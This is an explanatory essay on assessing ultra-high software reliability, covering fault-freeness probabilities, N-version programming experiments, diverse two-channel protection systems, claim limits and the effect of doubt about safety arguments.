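The same flaw caused both 737 MAX crashes, which came less than five months apart. An average failure rate per flight hour for all airliners is misleading in such a case, because most types never had the flaw, while every flight of the affected type was at risk. Rushby and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain what a software standard does.

Rushby and colleagues start from the fact that safety-critical software should be almost free of faults before the final checks begin. Nobody expects those checks to find any, and regulators would doubt the whole development process if the checks did. An evaluation that counted the faults removed would therefore give a standard that works well a score close to zero. They propose that the extra checks are meant to increase confidence that the software has no faults that could cause the failure in question.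 This degree of confidence is the probability of fault-freeness.

Let F be the probability of fault-freeness, and let q be the chance that the program fails on any one flight if it does have a fault. A program without faults never fails, so

P(no failure in n flights) = F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose F is 99 percent and q is one in 10,000. The average chance of failure is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million per flight. A program known to fail at random on one flight in a million would almost certainly fail during 100 million flights. But the possibly fault-free program has a 99 percent chance of completing all of them, because the first term in the formula doesn't shrink as the number of flights grows. This makes it possible to claim, as aviation rules require, that no failure is expected in the lifetime of an entire aircraft type.

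The formula also measures the benefit of a stricter standard. Over a long enough life, a faulty program is almost certain to fail, so the chance that the aircraft type ever suffers such a failure is about 1 − F. If tighter rules raise F from 98 to 99 percent, they halve that chance, even if nobody finds a fault as a result.

A regulator also needs some protection in case the program does have a fault. Test flights provide this, since a fault that often causes failures would probably have shown up. Nobody knows q, so Rushby and colleagues use the value that gives the worst prediction. The table shows the lowest chance, by this method, of avoiding a failure in future flights, which depends on their number relative to the flights already completed without failure.

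| Probability of fault-freeness | As many future flights as past ones | Ten times as many | A hundred times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

A new aircraft type may make 1,000 test flights, then 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime. Rushby and colleagues argue that, as with the staged release of self-driving cars, regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. A good record then supports another six months with a larger fleet.

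With F at 99 percent and 1,000 successful test flights, the chance of completing the next 10,000 without failure is at least 99.3 percent. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier formula, for an observer with no prior knowledge, gives only 9 percent, so nearly all the confidence comes from the development evidence. Even so, the people on those early flights may face a 0.7 percent chance that one of the flights fails catastrophically, which is a lot to accept from a single cause.

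The protection from test flights also depends on each flight being an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Daniels and Tudor object that software often violates this assumption. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February and started running on 1 March 2016 would have completed 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. In an airline fleet, every copy could fail on the same date. The objection does not affect F in the formula, because a program without faults handles leap years correctly, but it does mean that the protection against a faulty program is less reliable than the table suggests.

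### Where the confidence comes from

The theory's results are only as accurate as the value used for F. Rushby and colleagues suggest estimating F by asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of the kind of mistake those objectives address. They also suggest counting how many such programs have been used without a failure of that kind. They acknowledge that certifiers may be wrong and that a program that has not failed may still have a fault.

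Littlewood and Strigini had calculated in 1993 how far past success justifies trust in a development method. Suppose that each use of the method succeeds with the same unknown probability, and that an observer initially considers every value of this probability equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next use succeeds is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Ten successful projects justify 92 percent confidence that the next will succeed, and 99 percent confidence requires 98 successes. For ultra-high dependability, each success may take decades of operation to confirm. The estimate also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building one that controls the aircraft in flight.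 They conclude that a good development method by itself supports only modest claims.

Distinguishing between two good standards would be even harder. Researchers would need about 2,350 programs developed to each standard to show that one produces faulty programs 1 percent of the time and the other 2 percent, according to the formula for comparing two groups. They would also have to know which programs were faulty.

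In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) distinguishes two meanings of the probability that software is fault-free. It can be the share of programs in a population that have no faults, or an assessor's confidence that one particular program has none. Rushby and colleagues asked certifiers for the share, but a regulator deciding on a new aircraft needs the confidence. The two are the same only if the assessor has no reason to think the new program is better or worse than the others.

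Testing cannot fully supply this confidence either. A program that fails once in a trillion demands will pass any feasible test just as a perfect one would, so in the worst case, passing more tests never makes the assessor more confident that the program is perfect. Zhao therefore also considers quasi-perfection, which allows a tiny chance of failure, such as one in ten million. Tests can support this weaker claim, and it is almost as useful in practice. (Analysts also use both ideas for systems in which one of two channels may be fault-free.)

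### Testing whether a standard works

*A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) sets out what researchers would have to establish to prove the ideal result, that any program developed according to DO-178 is correct. It leaves aside the judgement of the certifiers who decide whether a developer has met the objectives. Graydon and Holloway consider it impossible for compliance to guarantee that software is correct or safe. At best, a standard makes it more likely that someone will notice a dangerous mistake before the software goes into use.

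Daniels proposes an experiment with existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would check it against the objectives for Level D. Another would check it for Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A. Researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent. This would show how many extra defects the work for each level finds in ordinary software, although two teams are too few to separate the effect of the level from differences in the teams' skill. It would show less about avionics software, which should have far fewer faults.

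Researchers also have to decide what it means for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway note that a standard could reduce uncertainty about a program or prevent particular mistakes that caused past accidents, or it might improve safety mainly by keeping incompetent companies out of the market or giving certifiers the power to insist on changes. These effects need different evidence. If a standard works by keeping incompetent companies out, a comparison of certified products will miss its benefit, because the dangerous products never appear in the data.

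At the 2014 workshop, the safety researcher John McDermid proposed studying whether standards work better at higher integrity levels. Researchers could check bug, incident and accident reports to see whether software at those levels has fewer dangerous faults. This would be more informative than German's comparison because it would focus on the dangerous faults. But companies hold most of the records and may fear that competitors or people suing them will use the information. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect the data and remove identifying details. They also suggest that companies let professional developers take part in experiments during working hours, since students may not be representative.

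A smaller study could ask several assessors what would satisfy the same objective. If they disagree, compliance means different things for different products. Agreement wouldn't show that the standard works, because an objective that assessors interpret consistently may still do nothing for safety.

Researchers can also test the individual techniques that developers use to meet a standard. Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 experiment by Warwick University's manufacturing group, which used designs for six car functions containing 48 deliberate errors. One person reviewed the designs by hand, another used a commercial checking tool, and a third used Modelworks, a D-RisQ tool based on mathematical proof. Tudor works at D-RisQ. All three people found all 48 errors, but Modelworks took roughly 60 to 80 percent less time, in one case 10 hours instead of 52. Because a different person used each method,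 some of this difference could be due to the people, though a repeat of one case at another company gave similar times.

The experiment measured a saving in time, but every method found all the planted errors, so the results could not show which method would miss fewer errors in a harder case. The only sign of a difference was a 49th error, which nobody had planted and only Modelworks found.

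## Adding a redundant layer

Engineers can also accept that a system will sometimes fail, and add a second one that works when it does. Suppose a reactor's shutdown system fails on one demand in 1,000. The engineers add another system, equally reliable, that can shut the reactor down by itself. If the two systems, or channels, fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

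This calculation is attractive because it replaces a long test with two short ones. By the rule of three, 3,000 failure-free demands on each channel would support a figure of one in 1,000 for each, whereas testing the pair directly would take 3 million demands. The calculation also implies that the second channel removes 99.9 percent of the first channel's failures, but it removes far fewer if the two tend to fail on the same demands.

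### Three versions and a vote

Butler and Finelli accept that physical breakdowns can be independent. If designers give redundant computers separate cases and power supplies and shield them from their surroundings, a part burning out in one does little to make a failure in another more likely. But software fails because of mistakes in reasoning, and two people can make the same mistake. The best-known way to add redundancy to software is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification and the system acts on the majority answer.

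In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions control a life-critical system and run once a second. Each version gives a wrong answer with probability p = 10⁻⁶ every time it runs. The system fails when at least two versions are wrong together. If they fail independently, the chance of a failure in an hour is

(3p² − 2p³) × 3,600 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 100 million. A single version would fail about once in 280 hours, so voting seems to make failures 330,000 times rarer.

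If the versions do not fail independently, Butler and Finelli can only place the system's chance of failure between 0 and about one in 100. It is 0 if no two versions ever fail on the same input. Their upper figure is the chance that any of the three versions fails during the hour. The true maximum is about half as high, one in 185, because the system fails only when at least two versions do. If the versions always failed in pairs, and each pair failed equally often, the system would reach this maximum and fail one and a half times as often as a single version. So we can't tell from how often each version fails whether voting prevents every failure or makes failures more common.

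### A century without a joint failure

Butler and Finelli describe how engineers could run the versions side by side, see no joint failures, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92 percent chance of producing no joint failures. If the engineers then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for the system, and the true rate would be more than 300 times higher. By the rule of three, a century without a joint failure supports only an upper bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour on the joint failure rate.

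A longer test would solve the problem, but it would also make the independence assumption unnecessary. The voting system fails at least as often as any two versions fail together, so showing that it is ultrareliable requires showing that joint failures are at least as rare. Measuring their rate directly takes as long as the life test that multiplying the versions' failure probabilities was supposed to avoid.

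Butler and Finelli also consider whether a mathematical model could predict joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. Researchers would have to check such a model on many sets of programs, each tested for more than 100,000 years. Experiments can disprove independence when programs fail together often enough to observe, but they can't establish it for programs that almost never fail.

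### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Working separately but from the same specification, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully tested reference program. They estimated that a million of these inputs, each representing an unusual event, would correspond to about 20 years of use.

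Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, whereas their individual failure rates predict about 126 such inputs if failures are independent. For three or more programs failing together, the prediction is about 0.5 inputs, and there were 704. The number of joint failures was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson could have rejected independence at a much stricter confidence level than the 99 percent they used.

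Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line. This oversight caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Programmers at different universities also shared mistakes, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

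Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles had developed N-version programming, and from three of his former students. They argued that better development methods would have removed most of the faults, and that their own six-version experiment had produced only rare identical faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the Los Angeles group had not tested for independence, and that counting identical faults could not replace such a test, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also noted that the group's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A 20-version experiment led by NASA, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent.

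Another critic objected that if two versions give different wrong answers, there is no false majority and the system need not produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Whether this matters depends on the system. They describe Swedish railway controls that turn the signals red whenever two programs disagree, so a disagreement is safe. A system that has to keep working needs a correct answer. (When Knight and Leveson's programs voted on each result separately, which would give the system more chances to find a majority, the results didn't change.)

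Voting still helped a great deal. A single version failed on average on 0.07 percent of inputs and a group of three on 0.004 percent, about an 18-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the average failure rate from 0.6 to 0.02 percent, a 30-fold improvement. Knight and Leveson said that a group's reliability may be lower than a calculation based on independence predicts. They did not say that nobody should use N-version programming.

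Large experiments of this kind have been rare because they are expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with many versions again. Researchers could now test far more versions than Knight and Leveson did, but versions written by the same model may share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

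### Why separate teams produce related failures

Programs written independently can still fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled these coincident errors mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their central idea is that some inputs are harder to handle than others.

Suppose 99 percent of inputs never cause a failure, and each of the rest defeats any given version with probability 0.1. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or one input in 1,000. If two versions fail independently on each hard input, the chance that both fail on an input chosen at random is

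0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Multiplying the versions' overall failure rates gives one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. If the first version has failed, the input must be a hard one, and so the second version has one chance in ten of failing as well. A backup therefore removes 90 percent of the failures instead of 99.9 percent.

In general, let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a version written for the task fails on it. If p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

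P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely for any real task. So even teams that work in complete isolation should expect their programs to fail together more often than they would if the failures were independent.

This changes if the teams use deliberately different methods, because what is hard for one method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula for this case, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and D. R. Miller:

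P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, the last term, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would. For example, if each method has trouble with 1 percent of inputs, as before, but no input is hard for both, the two channels never fail together.

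The methods in this example have to differ a great deal to do better than independence. If all of one method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, both fail on one input in 10,000. If a tenth are, both fail on one in 100,000. The chance falls below one in a million only if the methods share fewer than 1 percent of their hard inputs. Engineers can try to reduce the overlap, for example by having one channel of a reactor's protection system monitor temperature and the other pressure. But they can't get the size of the overlap from the formula, and they can seldom measure it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues observe in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* that it is easy to claim that a two-channel system is more reliable than either channel, but it can be difficult to assess how reliable it is.

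Experience with real systems hasn't provided a figure either. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus aircraft with diverse flight-control software have flown a very large number of hours, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that use diversity. This record, like that of DO-178 software, doesn't show how often the aircraft would have failed without the precaution.

### What a third channel adds

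Reliability engineers often use a simpler method called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures has common causes, such as a flood or a maintenance error, that disable every channel at once. The remaining failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability p and the system works as long as one channel does, the chance that a system of n channels fails is about

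βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.001 and β is 5 percent. Common causes then disable the whole system on 50 demands per million, however many channels it has. With two channels, independent failures add 0.9 per million, for a total of 50.9. The second channel therefore makes system failures about 20 times rarer. A third channel removes nearly all the remaining independent failures but lowers the total by less than 2 percent.

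The small benefit of the third channel follows from the assumption that a common cause disables all the channels. If some common causes disable only two of them, the third channel is more useful. More detailed models account for this by giving each kind of common cause its own probability. If half of the causes that disable the first two channels leave the third working, adding the third channel roughly halves the system's failures.

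Hard inputs can make the difference even larger. Suppose there are no common causes of the beta-factor kind, but 2 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a hard demand with probability 0.05. A channel still fails on one demand in 1,000, and two channels still fail together on about 50 per million. But the channels fail independently of one another on hard demands, so adding a third makes failures another 20 times rarer.

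The table compares these cases. The last row shows how often all the programs in a group failed on the same input. Its figures are averages over every possible pair and trio of Knight and Leveson's programs, calculated from their counts of joint failures.

| How the channels fail | Failures per million with one channel | With two | With three | Prevented by the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
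| 5% of failures have a common cause | 1,000 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| 2% of demands are hard | 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Knight and Leveson's programs | 702 | 13 | 1.1 | 11.9 |

The third channel's absolute benefit is small if failures are independent, because two channels already prevent nearly all system failures. It is also small in the beta-factor model, because the remaining failures would disable the third channel too. The third channel is most useful when the first two often fail together but the third still has a good chance of working.

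Data on one and two channels cannot show which of these assumptions is right. The beta-factor and hard-demand examples give the same figure for a single channel and nearly the same for a pair, but their values for adding a third channel differ about 50-fold. In Knight and Leveson's programs, a third version removed an average of 92 percent of the failures that remained with two, though the figure varied among trios because some programs shared more faults than others. The beta-factor model, fitted to the single programs and pairs, would have predicted about 3 percent. That model may still be right for pumps and generators, since a flood can disable all of them at once.

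To measure the third channel's benefit, engineers need to know how often it works when the other two have failed. If the other two fail together on 50 demands per million, engineers would see one joint failure in about 20,000 demands. Simulating that many would take two weeks at a minute each, and even a few joint failures would help to distinguish the beta-factor and hard-demand examples. But simulated demands don't include floods or careless maintenance. In a plant that needs its protection system once a year, the two channels would fail together about once in 20,000 years. Engineers therefore usually estimate the third channel's benefit by assuming how failures are shared, and few have the data to check that assumption.

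### Limits on what engineers may claim

Calculations for systems with several channels can produce extremely low failure estimates, so some regulators and assessors set a claim limit, a ceiling on how reliable they will assume a system to be, such as the 10⁻⁴ limit for British nuclear software mentioned earlier. Littlewood and Rushby report that UK assessors commonly accept no claim beyond about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system. The guidance they cite for civil nuclear systems recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ specifically for common-cause faults.

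Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as a judgement that some doubt always remains about things that affect every channel, such as whether the engineers understood the safety requirements. Adding a channel does not reduce that doubt if it has to meet the same requirements. A group of aviation certification experts from the Americas and Europe were similarly unsure whether careful development alone could make a single channel of complex software safe enough, so they recommended fault-tolerance techniques.

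A claim limit can also reduce the credit a precaution receives. In the example with hard demands, a third channel lowers the failure rate from 50 to 2.5 per million. With a limit of 10⁻⁵, the engineers may claim no better than 10 per million, so the third channel gets credit for preventing 40 failures per million instead of 47.5. A fourth channel would prevent more than two further failures per million but would get no credit.

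The limits also conflict with some requirements. The 10⁻⁷ required of Sizewell B's protection system, for example, is a hundred times lower than the recommended limit for common-cause faults. Unless the engineers can justify an exception, the plant cannot show that it meets its target.

Littlewood and Strigini reject a single limit for all systems. They point out that safety-related software ranges from nuclear protection systems that could in principle consist of a few lines of code to air traffic control systems spread over many computers. It would be surprising if assessors could be equally sure of both. But a fixed limit has the practical advantage that nobody can get past it by adding channels and multiplying their failure probabilities, and the evidence on joint failures gives good reason to prevent that.

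### A channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. Their idea came from Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct, so the requirement was only that the system fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably believe that it has no design faults.

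Call the complex channel A and the simple channel B. For A, the assessor estimates the probability of failure on demand, p_A. For B, the assessor estimates p_B, the probability that it has a fault that could ever cause a critical failure (one minus the probability of fault-freeness discussed earlier). The argument then goes as follows:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
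2. If B has no such fault, it never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
4. The chance that the system fails is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect, which is p_A × p_B.

The last step still multiplies two probabilities, but it avoids the problem of hard demands. If A fails, that may be evidence that the demand was hard, which would make a second channel with faults more likely to fail too. A perfect channel handles hard demands as well as easy ones. Whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the demand, so a hard demand doesn't change p_B.

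The argument also lets the assessor estimate B's benefit. If p_B is 1 percent, adding B is expected to remove at least 99 percent of A's failures. This is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. The assessor sees a 99 percent chance that B prevents all of A's failures and a 1 percent chance that it does not, in which case it may prevent none.

Common causes still have to be added. Littlewood and Rushby let C be the assessor's probability that a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement, affects both channels. To be cautious, they assume that the system then fails on every demand. The bound becomes

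P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where the capital letters are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels if they have no common fault. For a well-designed system, Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻³ for P_A, 10⁻² for P_B and 10⁻⁵ for C. The first row of the table uses these figures. The other rows show how the bound changes if the assessor can justify better ones.

| P_A | P_B | C | Failures from common causes, per 10 million demands | Other failures | Total |
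|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the method, uses the figures in the second row. Making B ten times more likely to be perfect removes 90 failures per 10 million demands. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ removes only about ten more, because nearly all the remaining failures in the calculation come from C. But the 10⁻⁵ for C comes from the claim limits, not from measurement. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for common causes alone, since the channels share little or no machinery. Using that figure lowers the bound in the third row about 90-fold without any change to the system.

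### Testing the assumptions

P_A is the easiest of the three numbers to support, because engineers can test channel A on realistic demands down to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. P_B is harder to support. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. Justifying 10⁻⁴ from a development method's record would take 9,998 earlier successes, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula. An assessor will rarely have that many comparable channels, and will have to rely on analysing the channel itself.

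A mathematical proof that B meets its specification is strong evidence, but the specification may be wrong, as the requirements for the 737 MAX's software were. Littlewood and Rushby therefore define perfection as the absence of critical failures rather than agreement with a specification. They also require engineers to replace the whole channel if the final tests or analysis reveal a fault in B, because the engineers can no longer claim that it was perfect.

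The argument requires the two channels to have almost nothing in common besides their safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the danger of a shared rule with an incident from 2005. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one its checks rated healthier. The chosen computer gave the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistake in assessing the computers' health therefore disabled both the backup computer and the alarm.

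Even if the channels share nothing, an assessor's opinions of them may be connected. Suppose an assessor isn't sure how well the developers understood the plant, and considers two possibilities equally likely. If they understood it well, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If not, both are nine times higher. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 10⁻⁵. But the average of the two products is

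(0.0002 × 0.002 + 0.0018 × 0.018) ÷ 2 = 1.64 × 10⁻⁵

so multiplying the averages understates the risk by about 40 percent. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such connections can come only from concerns common to both channels, and that a large enough C covers them. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd)*, are less willing to set the problem aside, and write that an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers will not be independent.

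Some applications may come closer to independence. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply the method to software that must finish each task by a deadline. Engineers estimate how long channel A takes by measuring it as it runs. Channel B contains only the critical code, and engineers use models of its program and processor to calculate the longest time it could take. A mistake in the measurements need not affect the calculation, so Burns and Littlewood argue that an assessor can treat doubts about the two as independent. They leave out one common cause of failure by assuming that the deadlines are right. If the deadlines are too long to keep an aircraft stable, it can go out of control even when both channels meet them.

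In a follow-up, *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) derive cautious conclusions about the same kind of system. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of the results, which does not require the assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B to be independent, as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts add up to 15 percent. The assessor can therefore be at least 85 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

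This is a statement of confidence, not the system's overall probability of failure. To calculate that probability, the assessor also has to estimate how often the system might fail if one of the claims is wrong. If it could fail on every demand, the overall probability could be as high as 15 percent, and a further channel would lower that figure only if it reduced the doubt about the claims.

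## Doubt about the safety argument itself

Engineers who calculate a low failure rate rely on assumptions that may be false. They may also have missed a hazard, chosen the wrong model or made an arithmetic error. If the calculated rate is very low, disaster can be more likely to result from such a mistake than from any failure they included. A precaution that lowers only the calculated rate then removes only a small part of the total risk.

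### Risk outside the calculation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

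The first term is the report's figure, weighted by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of a flaw. Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only one chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it is flawed, there is still only one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

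or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

In this example, a precaution that makes the reported risk ten times smaller, but does nothing if the argument is flawed, lowers the total risk by less than 0.1 percent. Having a second team check the argument would halve the total risk if it halved the chance of a flaw. An emergency shutdown that prevented half of all catastrophes, whatever their cause, would also halve the total risk.

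Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and give examples of mistakes in each. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Checking the units would have saved the probe, but checking Kelvin's arithmetic would not have corrected his estimate, because his mistake was in the theory.

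### The safety of particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, yet the Moon and stars still exist. An influential version of this argument, with about 30 steps, put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had one chance in 10,000 of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

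The RHIC collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument that experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the collider did not look more dangerous than before.

Ord and colleagues then consider the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Europe. The main fear was that it would create a black hole. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Since a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They think it overly bold to assume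 the chance is that low without a further argument, and call for more analysis.

That last probability largely determines the result, and they admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were only one in a million, the total probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹⁰ and the expected deaths would be 0.65. A physicist who finds the feared mechanisms implausible even without the safety report could reasonably choose one in a million.

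Calculating an even lower risk from the physics would not remove this doubt. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists had published no odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, though one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that the assumptions behind such a number are wrong is vastly greater than the number.

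### Whether this reasoning forbids everything

If a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, the true figure could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues therefore reject, for risks this small, the objection that a mistake could just as well have made the risk look too high, though they accept it for ordinary risks.

Another worry is that nobody can completely rule out disaster from any action, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar problem called Pascal's mugging, in which someone could block almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The pencil reply is less useful when that person can describe a mechanism,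 as the colliders' critics did, because someone then has to judge how plausible the mechanism is.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong, in which case the report's figure of one in a billion stands, and a 10 percent chance that they are right, in which case the estimate is one in a million. The combined estimate is still 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

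### A conservative bound

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work out what an assessor can claim without knowing anything about the case where the argument is wrong. The assessor makes a single statement, that the probability of failure on demand is below y, with doubt x that this is true. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the statement is true and on every demand if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

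y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

This bound comes from Ord and colleagues' formula by assuming that disaster is certain whenever the argument is flawed. It can never be lower than x, the doubt about the argument, however safe the system is thought to be. If the argument puts the chance of disaster at one in 10,000, an assessor would need to be at least 99.91 percent confident in that claim to conclude that the chance is no higher than one in 1,000.

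Suppose the doubt is one in 10,000 and a precaution lowers the claimed failure probability from one in a million to one in ten million. In the first row of the table, the bound falls by less than 1 percent. The other rows show how the result changes when the assessor knows something about the doubtful case. In the last row, each version of the system is assumed to have handled 1,000 demands.

| What the assessor knows about the doubtful case | Bound before the precaution, per million demands | Bound after it | Reduction |
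|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101.0 | 100.1 | 0.9% |
| The system fails on at most 1 percent of demands | 2.0 | 1.1 | 45% |
| The system has handled 1,000 demands without failing | 1.04 | 0.14 | 87% |

In every row, the bound falls by 0.9 failures per million demands, or 900 per billion. If the assessor's statement is true, the precaution may prevent nearly that many. The percentage in the first row is small because the doubt is so much larger than the improvement. The assessor therefore cannot claim a much safer system, but the precaution may still be useful. The bound also leaves out any failures the precaution would prevent if the statement is false, because it assumes that the system would then always fail, with or without the precaution.

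A short test lowers the bound so much because a system that failed every time would have failed on the first demand. After 1,000 successes, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor thought even that very unlikely. Bishop and colleagues give an example with more initial doubt. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands can at first claim only a failure probability of about one in 95, but after 50 failure-free demands can claim about one in 1,700. Further testing cannot lower the bound below the original one in 2,000 unless the assessor also gives the system some chance of having no faults.

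These improvements depend on a reliable test oracle. If the testers misunderstood the requirements in the same way as the engineers, the first row of the table would still apply.

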